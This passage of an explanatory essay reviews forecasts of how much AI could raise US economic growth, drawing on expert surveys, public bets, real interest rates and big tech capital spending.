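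Such delays occur because a firm that adopts a new technology has to retrain its staff and change how it works. Measured productivity can fall during this period before it rises, a pattern economists call the productivity J-curve.

But we would also see small gains today if weak links permanently limited the benefits. To tell these explanations apart, economists could compare firms that use the same AI models but adopted AI at different times. If the benefits are merely delayed, firms with three years' experience should be gaining much more than those with one. If weak links are the problem, the gains should level off soon after adoption. Well-run firms may adopt AI earlier, which would bias the comparison. A large company could avoid this by introducing AI in randomly chosen offices first and tracking all its offices for several years.

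Computers' share of business income offers another test. If the United States keeps spending $840 billion a year on data centres and 30% of the equipment's value wears out annually, the stock of equipment will level off at $2.8 trillion. To earn investors 10% a year after depreciation, it would have to bring in about $1.1 trillion annually, or 3.3% of GDP. Businesses produce about three-quarters of GDP, so this is roughly 4.4% of business income, slightly more than computers earned in 2000. If the share stays near 3%, either investors will earn less than 10% or spending will have to fall. If it rises because firms are using computers for work that people used to do, the long decline that Jones describes will have ended.

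## Surveys, bets and market prices

Forecasts of explosive growth still depend heavily on judgement because the data can't yet show whether AI's benefits are merely delayed. Surveys, bets and asset prices measure people's beliefs, which may be wrong. These measures are most informative about inputs when people name the constraint they expect, or when they all forecast growth for the same assumed level of AI. If their forecasts still differ under that shared assumption, they must disagree about what would hold the economy back.

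### Economists and AI insiders

In *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, Cunningham (2025) collected predictions of how much AI will add to annual growth and divided the forecasters into AI insiders and economists. Almost all the economists expect less than three percentage points, while the insiders expect much more, in some cases 30. As examples of the insiders' view, Moll and Imas cite Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who wrote that growth could reach 30% a year or more within the decade, and Sholto Douglas of Anthropic, who advises people to plan for "economic doublings" in the 2030s.

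Not every insider forecasts explosive growth. Jack Clark of Anthropic argued that US GDP could reach $44 trillion by 2030 under singularity-like conditions, according to EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (2026). Clark called the prospect outlandish, but it implies growth of only about 9% a year, or less in real terms if the $44 trillion includes inflation.

The table lists some of the forecasts in Cunningham's collection, with the main constraint behind each.

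| Forecast | Growth added per year | What limits growth |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.07 points | AI can affect only 20% of tasks, and automating them pays in only 23% of cases |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model | 0.15 points | Automation pays for only 23% of exposed tasks, and adoption is slow |
| IMF, for Europe | 0.2 points | Few exposed tasks; regulation could cut the gain by a further 30% |
| OECD (2024) | 0.25–0.6 points | Slowly improving industries take a growing share of the economy |
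| Goldman Sachs | 1.5 points | AI does no outdoor or physical work |
| Korinek and Suh | 18 points | Nothing, once AI can do every task |
| *GATE* | 30 points | Investment in computing power |

These figures are not strictly comparable, because some refer to TFP and others to output or output per worker. The largest are also model results rather than personal forecasts. Cunningham quotes Ege Erdil, who led the work on *GATE*, as saying that he doesn't personally expect US growth to average 30% over the next ten years.

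Slow adoption explains less of the low forecasts than it seems to. If automating every exposed task in Acemoglu's calculation were profitable, the gain would still be only about 0.3 percentage points a year. The assumption that AI can affect only a fifth of tasks limits the gain more, and that assumption is about AI rather than the economy. This fits Cunningham's view that forecasters mostly agree on the economics and disagree about how capable AI will become.

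### Forecasts that assume the same AI

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) tested that view for the Forecasting Research Institute in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy organisations, 38 superforecasters (people with exceptionally accurate forecasting records) and 401 members of the public. The questions took eight hours to answer on average.

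Respondents read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and robots can help in any home or factory. An ability counts only if AI can perform it as cheaply and reliably as a person. The scenarios do not specify how quickly people adopt the technology. On average, economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance and the moderate one 47%.

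The table shows each group's median forecast of annual US GDP growth, averaged over the five years before each date.

| Group | 2030 | 2030, if AI progress is rapid | 2050 | 2050, if AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

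Even the typical AI expert in this sample doesn't expect very capable AI to cause explosive growth. For 2050 in the rapid scenario, the median AI expert gave only a 10% chance of growth above 9.3%, and the median economist gave a 10% chance of growth above 7%.

Karger and colleagues find more disagreement within each group than between groups. They also find that disagreement about long-run growth is mostly about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how fast AI will improve. This contradicts Cunningham and suggests that people would still disagree about bottlenecks even if they agreed on how fast AI will improve.

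Economists named slow adoption, an ageing population, policy responses and possible infrastructure shortages as constraints. Many also pointed out that earlier general-purpose technologies took decades to affect growth. EconoTimes reports that the institute's analysts also cite limited supplies of energy and chips, and the time it takes to build data centres. In a Kent Clark Center poll of leading economists, Acemoglu said that the applications needed for substantial growth didn't exist yet, and that complex organisations would take time to adopt them.

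Most of these are delays, so they explain the 2030 forecasts better than the 2050 ones. By 2050, firms in the rapid scenario would have had 20 years to adopt AI that surpasses people at most tasks. An economist who still expects 3.5% growth must think either that the delays last more than two decades or that something else limits output permanently.

However, the survey covers only 2025–29 and 2045–49, so it could have missed a burst of growth in between. Someone who expected growth of 30% a year throughout the late 2030s, followed by a return to 3%, could have given the same answers as someone who expected no burst. The scenarios also describe AI only in 2030, so some of the disagreement about 2050 may be about later progress in AI. And when Karger and colleagues measured disagreement, they capped growth forecasts at 10%, so a forecast of 30% counted as 10%.

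The sample may also be unusual, because only about 3% of the invited experts completed the survey. Karger and colleagues adjusted the economists' results for experience and location but couldn't adjust for an interest in AI that might have led people to take part.

Korinek and colleagues got a higher forecast from the public by asking about AI and using their model to calculate what the answers implied. The median answers of the US adults they surveyed match their "substantial" scenario, with GDP 8% higher by 2030 and cognitive employment 4% lower. That adds almost two percentage points to annual growth, yet the public in the other survey expected growth of just 2.4%. People may not work out what their beliefs about AI imply for GDP, or they may expect bottlenecks that the model leaves out.

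### Why discussion has not narrowed the gap

In Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026), Matt Clancy, the sceptic in the 2023 debate with Besiroglu, describes two attempts to bring the sides together. The first was a 2022 tournament in which the Forecasting Research Institute asked 89 superforecasters and 80 AI experts for the chance that the world economy would grow more than 15% in some year before 2100. The median superforecaster said 5% and the median AI expert said 25%.

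Participants then read one another's arguments and could win rewards for predicting the other group's answers. Afterwards the AI experts' median was still 25%, while the superforecasters' had fallen to 2.5%. In a follow-up study, 22 people with opposing views on AI each spent 20 to 80 hours learning to summarise the other side's case to its satisfaction, but their forecasts didn't converge either.

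Clancy thinks the arguments on both sides are weak. Jones and Tonetti's model, for example, produces runaway growth under some assumptions and ordinary growth under others, so it gives readers little reason to change their minds. People instead rely on prior beliefs formed over a lifetime, mostly from evidence unrelated to AI.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, shows how much a piece of evidence should change a forecast. Evidence twice as likely in a world heading for fast growth as in one that isn't would raise a superforecaster's probability from 2.5% to about 5%, and an AI expert's from 25% to 40%. To raise the superforecaster's to 25%, the evidence would have to be 13 times as likely. A few years of 6% US growth might be evidence that strong, but it is hard to think of an argument about σ that would be.

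### Bets on fast growth

*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* describes Moll's bet, made in August 2026. The philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen staked $60,000 on fast growth, and Moll and Andrew Ho staked $240,000 against it.

The fast-growth side wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, inflation-adjusted US GDP per person is at least 15% above its previous peak. The previous peak is the highest figure for any quarter at least a year earlier, so a rebound from a recession wouldn't count. Only humans count as people, even if official statistics one day include AI systems in the population. The bet uses figures from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis and ends as soon as one quarter qualifies.

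At odds of four to one, each side breaks even on average if the chance of fast growth is 20%. The bet shows only that one side puts the chance above 20% and the other below, so 20% is not a consensus estimate. People who bet on growth are also not a random sample of experts.

Money is also worth less to people who have become much richer. If a dollar were worth half as much to them after such a boom, people betting on the boom would need to put its chance above a third for the bet to be attractive. MacAskill has agreed that any winnings will go to a charity working on AI safety or similar risks.

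More people had joined the bet by November. EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026) reports that Dwarkesh Patel had taken the fast-growth side and Robin Hanson the other, and that Moll was now risking $80,000 to win $20,000. In Hanson's own model, growth is 45% a year once machines can replace people, so someone can bet against 15% by 2033 and still expect explosive growth later.

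An earlier bet, described in Bet On It's *Explosive Growth Bet*, uses the 30% threshold. Matthew Barnett wins against Ted Sanders if world output or world primary energy use exceeds its previous yearly peak by 30% in any year before 2043. An industrial explosion like the one Binder describes would meet the energy condition, even if GDP left out much of it.

### What interest rates reveal

People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save and more reason to borrow. Borrowers then have to offer higher real interest rates (rates after inflation) to persuade anyone to lend. The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlin argue that long-term real rates should therefore reveal whether investors expect AI to transform the economy. The standard formula is

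real interest rate = ρ + η × growth rate of consumption

where ρ is again the discount rate and η the preference for even consumption. With ρ at 1% and η at 1, the real rate is about 3% when growth is 2%, and 31% when growth is 30%. Chow and his co-authors add that fear of human extinction would raise rates too, since people who expect to die have little reason to save. A rise in rates could therefore reflect either hope or fear.

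Ten-year inflation-protected US government bonds paid about 2% a year above inflation in 2025, much as they did in the mid-2000s. Investors clearly weren't close to certain that explosive growth would arrive within a decade. But it's much harder to tell from rates whether they saw a modest chance of it. The table uses the same values of ρ and η and assumes that growth over the next ten years will be either 2% or 30% a year.

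| Chance of 30% growth | Ten-year real interest rate |
|---|---|
| None | 3% |
| 10% | 4% |
| 25% | 6% |
| 50% | 9% |
| Certain | 31% |

A bond pays the same amount whether or not explosive growth occurs, and that amount matters little to people who have become 14 times as rich. Its price therefore depends mostly on the outcomes in which growth stays ordinary. A 10% chance of explosive growth would raise expected output after ten years to 2.5 times today's, equivalent to growth of more than 9% a year, but would raise the interest rate by only one percentage point. Changes in government borrowing could easily hide a difference that small.

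Interest rates might also stay low if investors expected the gains to go to other people. Workers who think AI will take their jobs have reason to save more, which pushes rates down even if output is about to surge. Investors may also be wrong about AI, and then market prices would be no better a guide than the surveys.

Interest rates could rise because AI companies borrow so much, even if nobody expects faster growth. In the podcast episode *Dylan Patel* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel and his guest discuss whether more than $10 trillion of AI investment by the end of the decade could raise rates enough to bankrupt some countries.

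### What technology companies' spending implies

Capital spending may be a better sign of what companies expect, because they lose money if the growth doesn't come. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) covers Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, whose combined capital spending rose from $155 billion in 2022 to $381 billion in 2025. Wachter and Wachter expected it to reach about $755 billion in 2026 and $1.09 trillion, or 3.4% of US GDP, in 2027.

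They then ask how productive AI would have to become for this investment to break even. In their model, the amount of capital a company wants is proportional to its productivity. The planned spending breaks even if productivity in the AI sector rises about 2.7-fold. That boom alone would add five percentage points to GDP by 2030, or just over one point a year.

The other scenarios allow for further booms of the same size, with a 50% chance of one in each of two years. In the most favourable case, GDP is 58 percentage points higher by 2030 and AI makes up 39% of the economy. This would add about 12 points a year to growth, well short of explosive growth.

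Only the first five points come from the spending itself. Wachter and Wachter chose the 50% chance to represent maximum uncertainty and to cover the range of industry forecasts, so the higher figures partly reflect AI companies' own forecasts. They also assume that the companies are right on average. The companies may instead be spending to avoid falling behind one another, or to take customers from other firms, which would raise their profits by more than it raised GDP.

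The spending also doesn't show which constraint the companies expect. Wachter and Wachter accept that growth could stall if AI needs physical inputs whose supply can't keep up, but they model this only as the chance that no further booms occur.

Their model helps explain why interest rates could stay low. Long-run growth averages about 7% a year, but it is so uncertain that people want safe assets, which limits the rise in the safe interest rate to half a percentage point. The extra return that investors demand for holding shares rises by about three percentage points.

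Other economists take seriously the possibility that the companies are wrong. According to Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026), macroeconomists surveyed for December expect continued growth and most often put the start of the next recession in 2029 or later. They name a collapse in AI spending as the most likely cause of a recession.
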